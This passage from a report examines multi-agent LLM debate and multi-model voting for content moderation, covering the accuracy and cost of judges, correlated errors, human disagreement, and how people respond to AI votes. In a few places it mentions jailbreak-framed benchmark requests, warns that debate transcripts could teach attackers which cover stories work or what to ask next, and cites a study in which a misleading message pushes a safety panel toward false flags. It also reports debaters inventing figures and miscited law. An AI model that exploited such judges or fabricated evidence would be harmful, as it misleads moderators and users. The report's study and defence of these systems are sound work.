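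### Agreement, cost and the number of rounds

Lin and colleagues tested the system on HAJailBench, their set of 11,100 chatbot replies that people had scored for safety. Eleven model configurations had produced the replies to 100 harmful requests, which the researchers put either plainly or in one of 11 jailbreak forms. They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

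κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the judge agrees with the human label, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024), single prompt | 0.76 | $9.03 |
| Qwen3-14B (2025), critic, defender and judge | 0.73 | $4.13 |
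| Qwen3-14B, an earlier multi-agent design called JailJudge | 0.55 | $4.30 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (2024), guard model | 0.35 | not given |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B (2024), guard model | −0.01 | $0.12 |

Debate brought a small model close to GPT-4o, but not past it, for less than half the price at summer 2025 rates. The labels may slightly favour GPT-4o, because annotators rechecked a human score only when it, GPT-4o's score and a DeepSeek model's score were more than two points apart. A human mistake that both models shared therefore stayed in the data. The result for Llama Guard 3 is hard to accept as it stands, because it would mean that a widely used guard model did no better than chance. All the judges in the table are now more than a year old, so the trade-off between one large model and several small ones may have changed.

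The researchers also varied the number of rounds with Qwen3-14B.

| Debate rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.726 | 0.722 |
| Cost per 10,000 replies | $1.15 | $2.66 | $3.33 | $3.85 | $4.03 | $4.31 |

Three rounds scored best, but three quarters of the improvement came from the first round. Lin and colleagues suggest that small models' mistakes build up in longer debates. That is plausible, though the drop from three rounds to four is only 0.009 and they give no margin of error. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a fixed number of rounds by stopping the debate once the judges' answers settle.

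### A record for audit and a policy that operators can swap

Aetheria (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) handles images as well as text. It takes about seven seconds per item, not counting the time to describe an image. Its designers intend it for audits and users' appeals, not for screening every post.

The system uses five agents. A preprocessor turns images into text, and a supporter retrieves similar past cases and notes how they differ from the new one. A strict debater assumes the worst, while a loose debater looks for an innocent context. The two argue for two rounds, and each gives a risk score between 0 and 1 in every round. An arbiter then applies three rules in order. If the loose debater has shown a harmless context, the item is safe. Otherwise, if the strict debater has found a concrete violation, the item is unsafe. If neither condition is met, the item is safe.

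This order favours the bus post. The loose debater only has to show that the author condemns the insult, and the arbiter should then clear the post, however bad the insult is. If the arbiter flags it anyway, the author knows to argue about the context, because under these rules a flag can only mean that the arbiter did not accept it.

On their own test set, He and colleagues report an F1 score of 92 for text, compared with 90 for the best guard model they tried. For images paired with text, the scores were 84 and 75. Without debate, the arbiter scored 87 on text and 70 on the pairs, so debate helped most where the image and the words had to be read together. A second round of debate left F1 on the pairs at 85.0, with slightly fewer false flags and slightly more missed harms.

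In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), the debaters argue from a policy document. The system cuts the document into passages of about 1,000 characters and retrieves the three most similar to the item. An attacker argues that the item breaks the policy and could lead to harm, and a defender argues that it complies or falls under an exemption. After two rounds, the judge writes an analysis of at least 300 words and then gives two scores from 1 to 3:

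total = policy score + practical harm score

A total of 2 or 3 is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe. An item that clearly breaks the policy but could do little harm is therefore rated borderline (3 + 1). A user who saw only the verdict would not guess this.

An operator can change CourtGuard's rules by swapping its policy document. Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and tested the system on 100 edits. It judged 90% correctly, as did gpt-oss-safeguard with the rules in its prompt, while the ordinary gpt-oss model got 86%. The researchers also wrote new instructions for all three roles, with examples of what counts as vandalism, though they credit the result to the swap alone. On eight safety benchmarks, CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy, one point above the best guard model.

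Users are well placed to notice one kind of retrieval failure. If the system did not retrieve the passage containing H2's exemption for quotations, the defender would have to argue for the bus post without its best point. The post's author could look up the full rule and see what was missing, but only if the platform disclosed which passages the models had read.

| System | What a user could be shown | How its designers tested the explanations |
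|---|---|---|
| Critic, defender and judge | The five aspects, each side's arguments and ratings, the judge's explanation and score | No test |
| Aetheria | Similar past cases, the debate with scores for each round, the rule the arbiter applied | Two worked examples |
| CourtGuard | The retrieved policy passages, the debate, the judge's analysis and two scores, the declared winner | Examples and a legal expert's review of 33 cases |

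None of the three is much more accurate on text than the best single model in its own tests. Unless cost is the deciding factor, a platform would choose one of them mainly for the record it leaves.

### Arguments before the verdict and summaries after it

In all three systems, the judge reads the debate before deciding, so what the critic says can affect the verdict. A platform could instead have a model summarise the reasons for a verdict already made, as in the drafted justifications that Kath and colleagues describe.

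If the critic wrote that the user who wrote the bus post called immigrants vermin, the user can challenge that sentence as a mistake that may have caused the flag. The platform can test the challenge by deleting the sentence and running the judge again. This test wouldn't work on a summary written after the verdict, because the summary couldn't have affected the verdict. But if the platform adopted the summary as its own reason, the user could still hold the platform to it.

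An input may also have had no influence on the verdict. The debates did affect verdicts on average, since kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.74 when Lin and colleagues added three rounds, but that average does not show which argument decided a particular case. One rerun would not settle this either, because CourtGuard's judge runs at a temperature of 0.7, which lets its output vary between runs. The platform would have to run the judge several times with the disputed sentence and several times without it.

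A platform that reruns the judge after a user objects would also have to recreate the original conditions. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) reports that AI agents on public forums responded differently to identical content depending on factors including the model's version, its provider and the operator's instructions. If the platform kept the transcript but not these settings, the new verdict could differ for reasons unrelated to the user's objection.

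CourtGuard's judge writes its analysis before its scores, so the analysis can affect them. But the analysis may equally justify a decision the model had in effect already made, as Na found with a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict.

### How the designers tested interpretability

He and colleagues state that their experiments confirm that Aetheria can produce detailed and traceable audit reports, but the experiments measured the accuracy of its verdicts. The evidence about the reports is two illustrated cases, one on dangerous chemicals and one on implicit hate speech. These show that the system can produce a readable record, but not how often the record is sound. He and colleagues also describe the system as comparable to manual review in interpretability, without comparing the two. Lin and colleagues also call their system's outputs interpretable, but they tested only the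 scores.

Suleymanov and colleagues ran CourtGuard on privacy and copyright cases under EU law and had a legal expert review 33 of them. The expert agreed with 31 (93.9%), and they report that this agreement covers the reasoning as well as the verdicts. This is the best evidence of the three, but the expert had also guided the design of the test and saw the verdicts alongside the reasoning. Someone who had ruled on the cases first might have agreed less often. The expert's agreement also doesn't show that a user could find a flaw in the reasoning.

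No research paper published since the start of 2025 seems to include a trial in which people read a multi-agent transcript about their own content. The closest is probably *Beyond Detection* (2025), in which participants read a debating system's explanations of claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had also checked. The system misjudged 99 of 448 claims, and the researchers included wrong verdicts to see whether the explanations would mislead people. But the participants had not written the claims, so they had no private knowledge of what the author meant and no reason to appeal.

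A trial with real users might well find that they like the transcripts but catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw the separate parts of an AI's advice, along with explanations, followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. The first group did better because they followed the AI more often and it was right 75% of the time, not because they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

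### Long transcripts, invented evidence and assigned roles

One of the Wikipedia edits that CourtGuard judged added twelve words about pawns in chess. The instructions for that test call for 200 to 300 words from each debater and 250 to 400 from the judge, so the editor could receive an explanation of up to 1,000 words. Researchers have to take precautions to get people to read such debates properly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), participants had to stay on each turn for a minimum time, and the researchers still excluded 31 of 400 for failing questions about the story or reading too fast. A person whose post was removed is probably more motivated than a paid participant, but a moderator with a queue has less time than either of them.

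In the pawn ruling, CourtGuard called the edit vandalism because it repeated what the page already said and added nothing of value. Wikipedia's policy reserves the term for deliberate damage, so the editor could reply that the added sentence was pointless but not malicious. The edit may still have been vandalism, but that one reason gives the editor something definite to answer, and the other several hundred words might only make it harder to find.

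Long arguments also give models more room to make things up. CourtGuard instructs the debaters to estimate how much effort a harmful reply would save someone, and the judge's score for practical harm depends partly on whether the saving is above 30% or 60%. The debaters have only the item and a few passages of policy, so a precise figure such as "87.5% less research" is still a guess. They are also invited to cite historical precedents but are given nothing to search.

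Quotations from the policy are easier to check, because software can search the document for the exact words. It can't easily tell whether a real provision supports the claim it is cited for. For example, Suleymanov and colleagues' own paper cites Recital 59 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as stating that the law does not prohibit advice that helps someone else process data. But Recital 59 is about how people exercise their rights over their data, such as by asking for access or deletion.

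Few users would check whether a quotation is real. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), online participants rated a chatbot's statements as more accurate when they came with citations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who relied on the evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who relied on its explanations tended to trust it more. Readers who are most inclined to believe an invented quotation may therefore also be the least likely to look it up.

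Users may also mistake a spirited defence for a sign that the case was close, when the defender is arguing because it was instructed to. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate opinion questions and told them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group of models, they reported strong agreement with the other model in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, compared with 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet more than 90% of the models' final answers matched their initial ones. The questions had no right answers, so the figures may not carry over to safety rules, but they are a good reason not to treat a transcript's tone as a measure of doubt.

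A role's name also doesn't reliably predict its effect. In tests by He and colleagues, Aetheria caught more harmful image-and-text pairs without its loose debater, which argues for innocence, as one would expect. But it caught fewer harmful images on their own, 65% instead of 85%. A defence is better evidence of a real dispute if the defender was free to concede, as CourtGuard's was in the Wikipedia test, where it was told to admit when an edit was indefensible.

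### What to withhold and what to tell the user

Platforms have good reason to keep some transcripts from users, because they would help the people the rules are meant to stop. CourtGuard instructs the defender to name the critical steps that a harmful reply leaves out and the skills that someone would still need. If the reply is about making a weapon, that list would show an attacker what to ask for next. A transcript could also reveal which cover story worked on the defender, and Lin and colleagues warn that attackers might learn to exploit the debate.

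That reason does not apply to every explanation. Telling the person who wrote the bus post that the system mistook the quoted insult for their own view reveals nothing dangerous. A bigot could use the same information to disguise an insult as a quotation, but could get the idea just as easily from the published rule.

At the least, a user needs to know which content the decision covers, what the whole rule says, including its exemptions, and what the system believed about the content that brought it under the rule. If the defender raised an exemption, the user also needs to know why it failed. The notice should make clear that a machine decided and say how to reach someone who can change the decision. For the bus post, it could read:

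> We removed your post about a man on a bus. Rule H2 forbids comparing a protected group to animals, but you may quote such a comparison to condemn it. Our automated system classified "immigrants are vermin" as your own view and detected no condemnation. If that is wrong, you can tell us who said it and why you repeated it. A person will read your reply.

The author can answer that in a sentence. A notice about the weapon could take the same form, naming the kind of help at issue without mentioning the missing steps.

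Such a notice is a summary written after the verdict, and it could leave out the decisive argument. The platform should copy the decisive claim from the judge's text instead of having a model rephrase it. It should also give the full transcript to the person who hears the appeal, who can then check whether the user received the real reason and whether the user's answer addresses it.

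## What a split vote among models reveals

A vote breakdown such as "Unsafe, 4 to 1" is short enough to fit in any notice. The same count can be strong or weak evidence for the verdict, depending on how often the models make the same mistakes, so it is a less reliable measure of whether the verdict is right than it looks. A close vote is weak evidence that people would disagree about the post too.

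### What five votes are worth

Suppose five judges each get 80% of posts right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If the five always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and four of the judges add nothing.

The difference is much larger for a single unanimous vote. Suppose a post is as likely to be safe as unsafe before the vote. Each independent vote for "unsafe" multiplies the odds that the post is unsafe by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each vote for "safe" divides them by 4.

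| Vote of five independent judges | Odds that the majority is right | How often they vote this way |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 33% |
| 4 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 4 to 1 | 26% |

Five judges that always make the same mistakes will always vote 5 to 0, with 4 to 1 odds of being right. Their unanimous vote is no stronger evidence than a 3 to 2 vote from equally accurate independent judges. Someone who sees "5 to 0" beside a post can't tell which kind of panel produced it. Even a long run of unanimous votes wouldn't show which kind it was, because very accurate independent judges would rarely split either.

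Assuming even starting odds also makes a flag look more reliable than it is. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter, the odds before the vote are about 344 to 1 against. Five independent votes to flag bring the odds to about 3 to 1 in favour. Five votes from judges that always make the same errors bring them only to 86 to 1 against, so nearly all of that panel's unanimous flags would be wrong.

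### How often models make the same mistake

Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a standard formula for the chance that two judges are both wrong about the same item:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If the error rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, both judges are wrong 0.5% of the time. If the weaker judge also makes every mistake that the better one makes, both are wrong 5% of the time, which is ten times as often.

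The correlation among language models seems to be substantial. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a model was wrong if it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

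n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, five would be worth about 2, and no panel of any size could exceed 2.6. The nine together were right 72.0% of the time, while the best of them alone was right 71.8% of the time.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The vote was still informative, since accuracy fell from 90.9% on unanimous items to 63.1% on the rest. The difficulty of the items doesn't explain much of the correlation between the models' errors. On items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

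The result is similar for toxic comments, where the task is moderation rather than comparing sentences. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 models labelled 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. By the same kind of calculation, their 32 votes were worth about 1.7.

Choosing models from different companies makes a panel's votes more independent, but by less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger effect of sharing a developer, but also that accurate models share more of their errors, which fits the drop Kohli found. Gorbett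 and colleagues used simple classifiers to read models' judgements from their internal states. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

In Kohli's experiment, asking the models to reason before they answered slightly increased the correlation, so votes from a panel that writes rationales may be no more independent than votes from one that doesn't. Agreement among repeated answers from a single model is no more reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers to each question from the models tested. In one set of results on hard science questions, a model's answers largely agreed on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those were wrong. Hu and Qu (2026) found in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* that a misleading message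 that every model reads before voting can also push a whole panel towards false flags.

An operator can detect some shared errors without paying people to label posts. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check alone could establish that at least 11% were. An operator could similarly ask a moderation panel whether rule H2 forbids the bus post and, in a separate prompt, whether H2 allows it. But models that all mistake the quoted insult for the author's own view would probably answer both questions consistently, so the check would miss their error.

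### Adding the models' reasons to the count

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested whether the reasons behind the votes help identify comments that people disagree about. They gave five prompts to one model, GPT-5.4-Nano. One prompt emphasised preventing harm, and the others emphasised context, community norms, free expression and the law. Under each prompt, the model voted to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. The 1,000 test comments came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which preserves each person's ratings instead of merging them into one label.

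The method computes two numbers for each comment:

q = votes for the more popular verdict / 5

S = average of sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) over the ten pairs of justifications

To get S, another model converts each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. The verdicts count as agreeing if q is at least 0.80, so a 4 to 1 vote is agreement and only a 3 to 2 vote is disagreement. The reasons count as similar if S is at least 0.72, a threshold that Wawer and Chudziak chose using 200 other comments. Combining the two measures gives four groups. Human disagreement is the spread of people's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

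| Models' votes | Models' reasons | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 or 4 to 1 | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| 5 to 0 or 4 to 1 | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| 3 to 2 | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |
| 3 to 2 | Different | 635 | 0.73 |

People disagreed more about the comments that split the models. But the models split 3 to 2 on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a platform that sent every such case to a person would send about three quarters of all comments. The choice of prompts probably accounts for many of these splits, since one copy of the model is told to protect speech and another to prevent harm. A platform could make its votes look closer or more decisive by changing the instructions it gives the copies.

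The usual way to turn a vote into a measure of uncertainty is its entropy:

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is 0 bits for a 5 to 0 vote, 0.72 for 4 to 1 and 0.97 for 3 to 2. It isn't obvious whether a 4 to 1 vote should be treated as much closer to 3 to 2 than to 5 to 0, as entropy does, or grouped with 5 to 0, as the four-way sorting does.

| Signal | Correlation with human disagreement | AUROC |
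|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Difference between the reasons | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Votes and reasons combined | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on 200 comments with human ratings | 0.43 | 0.73 |

AUROC is the chance that a comment from the most disputed quarter gets a higher score than a comment from the rest, and guessing would give 0.5. The combined signal beats the votes alone and comes close to the trained classifier, which needed people's ratings for training. But the combined signal is still weak. It accounts for about 17% of the variation in human disagreement (the squared correlation), compared with about 12% for vote entropy.

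The role of the models' reasons is also harder to interpret than the scores suggest. Overall, people disagreed more about comments when the models' reasons differed more. But in the four groups, people disagreed more about comments with similar reasons, whichever way the models voted. The relationship may be too complicated for a single threshold to capture.

Wawer and Chudziak suggest sending human reviewers the cases where models give similar reasons but split on the verdict, because these may involve a conflict of values. Human disagreement was highest in this group, but it contained only 127 comments. The most disputed quarter of all comments contained about 250, so reviewers who saw only the 127 would miss at least roughly half of that quarter.

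One comment in the group complained that unnamed people had lost touch with reality and were destroying what others had built. The copies focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, and those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. The split could reflect a conflict between protecting a group and protecting political speech, but it may also have occurred because the comment didn't make clear who "these people" were. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method can't distinguish these two explanations.

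The results were similar with two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3. But when all five prompts were identical, the combined signal did no better than the reasons alone, so its advantage depended on the different perspectives. The study did not repeat the runs to see how much the votes varied by chance, and no moderators took part.

The method predicts disagreement among people rather than mistakes by the panel, which is a bigger limitation for contesting decisions. Suppose four copies flag the bus post and the fifth clears it because the author is quoting someone else. The 4 to 1 vote counts as agreement, and Wawer and Chudziak treat agreement with similar reasons as suitable for an automated decision, so no one would review the post even though the fifth copy was correct.

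### People split on these posts too

People can disagree about a post without anyone making a mistake. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built the corpus that Wawer and Chudziak used. In 2019 they had 11,143 online workers in the US rate 50,070 comments on ten questions, including whether a comment dehumanises a group. They model the answers as

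log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log of the odds that a person gives a certain answer instead of the next milder one. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment has to be for the question to apply, α is how high the person sets the bar, and τₖ is the size of the step up to that answer. Two people with different values of α should often give different answers about the same comment. Kennedy and colleagues ask only that each person apply their own standard consistently.

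Much of the disagreement is over whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. In HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three were not unanimous on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they were split only between hate speech and offensive. A platform that removes hate speech but allows offensive posts has to make that distinction.

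The annotators had also marked the words that justified their labels, so Muhumuza and colleagues could check whether people who disagreed had noticed different things. They measured the overlap as

J = words that both people marked / words that either person marked

On posts that annotators split between hateful and offensive, 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels had an overlap above 0.5 in the words they marked, and some marked identical words. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who chose different labels (0.59) as for pairs who chose the same one (0.57). Highlighting the decisive words would therefore do little to settle such a case, because the annotators often already agree on which words matter. With only three annotators per post, though, a 2 to 1 split might also mean that one of them was careless.

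Experienced moderators also disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million entries from five years of moderation logs in 24 Reddit communities. In about one in seven cases, at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same post or comment. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the others. The communities had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the rate may be lower elsewhere.

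Some of these disputes arose from mistakes rather than differences of judgement. Nearly half of the actions in disputed cases were in cases involving a bot, where typically a person restored something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because "tren" was a banned term. When both moderators were human, the one who reversed the decision had served an average of 51 days longer, which suggests that some reversals corrected a newcomer's mistake.

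Language models did worst on comments where human moderators had overruled each other. Alipour and colleagues tested six models using a version of F1 that gives approvals and removals equal weight. The best, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 when moderators had not disagreed and about 0.51 when they had. Guessing in the disputed cases would score about 0.5. The models are now old, and they saw only the comment and the community's description and rules, while the moderators could read the whole thread.

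A vote count can't show why the voters disagreed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* separates disagreements caused by misunderstood tasks, unclear policies and different values. For example, some annotators who were asked to judge a chatbot's reply marked it unsafe because the *user's* message was harmful, a mistake that better instructions would fix. A policy against "offensive language" that doesn't mention quotations needs rewriting. When values conflict, someone with the authority to choose between them has to decide.

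### What a platform can call the count

A platform shouldn't present a 4 to 1 vote as an 80% chance that the verdict is right. The true chance could be far higher or far lower, depending on how independent the models' votes are and how common violations are. To publish a probability, the platform would have to measure it by having careful reviewers check a random sample of the panel's past 4 to 1 flags and reporting how many were correct. It would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the models, the prompts or the rule. The result would be an average over all such flags, and the ones that people appeal may be wrong much more often.

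The vote count also doesn't show what people think. Li and colleagues compared the share of 32 models that called a comment toxic with the share who did in a group of at least 50 people. The models' share estimated the people's share about as accurately as asking one or two randomly chosen people would have. A panel of five models is unlikely to be more accurate.

Models can also agree closely with each other while using a scale differently from people. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine models answer the questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The models ranked the comments in much the same order as people did, but they seemed to set a much higher bar for calling a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. On the question about violence, the models agreed closely even though their answers didn't follow the intended order, in which "strongly agree" should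 require a more severe comment than "agree".

Even a real poll would need a description of who took part. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated small panels of people rating pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged between 24 and 28 pairs for bias, while panels of other raters marked those pairs safe.

What a platform can accurately report is how many automated checks reached each verdict and what those checks had in common. It can also give the dissenting reason, which is more useful to the post's author than the count. For the bus post, the notice could read:

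> Four of five automated checks flagged this post. All five used the same AI model with different instructions. The check that did not flag it included a note that you may be quoting someone else.

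## Showing people the votes of several AI advisers

When several AI advisers agree, people are more likely to follow them, whether the advisers are right or wrong. When the advisers disagree, people tend to rely more on their own judgement, which helps if the majority is wrong but makes them less accurate if it is right. The evidence comes from predictions about incomes, car prices and reviews, not judgements about harmful content. No experiment below gave people a bare vote count like the one in the bus post's notice.

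### Fifty decisions with one, three or five advisers

For *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people through the crowdsourcing site Lancers and ran their experiments in Japanese. Each participant made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average.

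In the main study, 260 of the participants had one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple model that makes a prediction by checking one fact after another. The researchers kept only trees that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right (70%), but the trees' mistakes only partly overlapped. GPT-4o wrote a short reason for each prediction, based on the three facts that most influenced it.

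Participants first gave their own answer and said how confident they were. They then saw the advisers one at a time, each with a prediction and a reason, and had to tick the facts that the adviser had relied on. Finally, they answered again. Comparing the two answers gives two measures:

RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right

RSR = right first answers kept / cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong

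RAIR stands for relative positive AI reliance and RSR for relative positive self-reliance. For a panel, "the AI" means the majority of advisers. Unlike the recovery rate, RSR leaves out cases where the wrong advice matched the person's own first answer.

People gave more accurate final answers with three AI advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. These gains amount to about two more correct decisions in 50. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers did not significantly beat one on any task. Someone who always copied a single adviser would have scored 70%, which is higher than the median on the dating task with three advisers.

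Tsuchiya and Baba infer that there is a best number of AI advisers, but their groups of about 30 people per task were too small to identify it. On the dating task, the improvement with five advisers rather than one was close to statistically significant.

### Unanimous and divided votes

The advisers' votes affected people much more than the number of advisers did. Each cell in the table gives RAIR first and RSR second.

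| Vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 90%, 21% | 54%, 42% | 59%, 32% |
| 2 to 1 | 46%, 60% | 31%, 75% | 37%, 65% |
| 5 to 0 | 99%, 20% | 68%, 58% | 63%, 44% |
| 4 to 1 | 80%, 51% | 35%, 50% | 43%, 62% |
| 3 to 2 | 31%, 68% | 22%, 84% | 24%, 67% |

When three advisers voted on the income task, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the majority's correct answer 46% of the time after a 2 to 1 vote and 90% of the time after a unanimous one. But when the majority was wrong, people whose first answer was right kept it 60% of the time after a 2 to 1 vote and only 21% of the time after a unanimous one. The pattern was the same but weaker in the other tasks.

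With five advisers, people's accuracy improved over their first answers on all three tasks after a 4 to 1 vote, but on none after a 3 to 2 vote. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that even one dissenting adviser makes people less likely to follow the majority. On reoffending and dating, people switched less often after a 4 to 1 vote than after a unanimous one. There is much less evidence that the dissent helped them resist a wrong majority. RSR, the share of correct first answers that people kept when the majority was wrong, rose from 20% to 51% on income, but the difference was not significant, and it fell from 58% to 50% on reoffending. These figures are imprecise because there were probably few cases in which four of five advisers were wrong and the participant had started right.

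Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them might seem sensible. Yet on income, three unanimous advisers did not improve people's accuracy. The published averages suggest why. When such a panel contradicted people's first answers, they switched 84% of the time and ended up right 57% of the time. If the panel was right in a share p of these cases, then

0.90p + 0.21(1 − p) = 0.57

which gives a p of about 0.52. The panel was therefore right only about half the time when people disagreed with it. In most of the cases that the panel got right, people had already given the same answer. The estimate is rough, because it combines averages taken across participants, but unanimous flags that people appeal could be unreliable for the same reason.

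The researchers didn't control which cases got a unanimous vote, and those cases were probably easier. In the three-adviser income group, people's confidence in their first answers averaged 3.90 out of 6 on cases where the advisers later agreed with each other and 3.47 on the rest. Some of the difference in switching between unanimous and split votes may therefore come from the cases themselves.

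### Agreement that says nothing about accuracy

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model gave an overall verdict on each car based on its photos and specifications together, and two partial verdicts based on each alone. Everyone saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the partial ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, which meant that participants could not use agreement to judge whether to trust the advice.

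| | Overall verdict only | Partial verdicts shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agree: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Partial verdicts agree: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Partial verdicts disagree: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Partial verdicts disagree: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People treated the agreement as confirmation anyway, which led them to follow more right advice and correct fewer errors. At these rates, revealing the agreement raises accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The figures for wrong advice are based on only eight cars in each group, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

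Showing participants that the advisers disagreed had no effect. The researchers suggest that participants may not have known how to interpret the disagreement, since each written explanation covered only its own part of the evidence and none explained the conflict. The overall verdict may also have seemed to settle the matter. A notice that reports a ruling with a 4 to 1 vote also shows disagreement alongside an overall decision, so readers could ignore the dissent for the same reason.

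### Evidence, pressure, permission and confusion

Two common explanations for why people follow a majority are informational conformity, where they take agreement as evidence that the majority is right, and normative conformity, where they go along to fit in or avoid friction. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging simple images, people went along with a group's plainly wrong answer in 37% of trials on average.

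Tsuchiya and Baba find signs of both. One participant wrote that after repeated disagreement from the AIs, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." Another wrote that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring". The researchers also tested whether people who felt more pressure, or who rated the AI as more intelligent than themselves, switched more often. Three of these 18 correlations were significant, all in groups with several advisers. With that many tests, about one would be significant by chance. (For one of the three, the paper's text names the three-adviser income group and its table the five-adviser group.)

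The votes seem more likely to influence people as evidence than as social pressure. Average ratings of pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and were no higher with a panel than with one adviser. In a follow-up, 88 new participants had three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. People relied on these advisers no more than on the plain ones, though one might expect the human-like advisers to have more influence if social pressure were the main cause.

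People also seem to treat repetition as evidence when all the answers come from one model. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some participants who saw ten outputs for the same question took consistency among the outputs as a sign of accuracy. One said they offered "a little bit more confirmation".

Pressure to conform may matter more on questions with no right answer. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) reports that people who discussed social issues with several AI agents felt more pressure to conform, and moved further towards the agents' opinions, than people who talked to fewer. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that people were also more willing to accept an argument after watching one AI change its mind and accept it partway through the conversation. A debate transcript in which the defender eventually gives in,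 even for a poor reason, might affect a reviewer in the same way.
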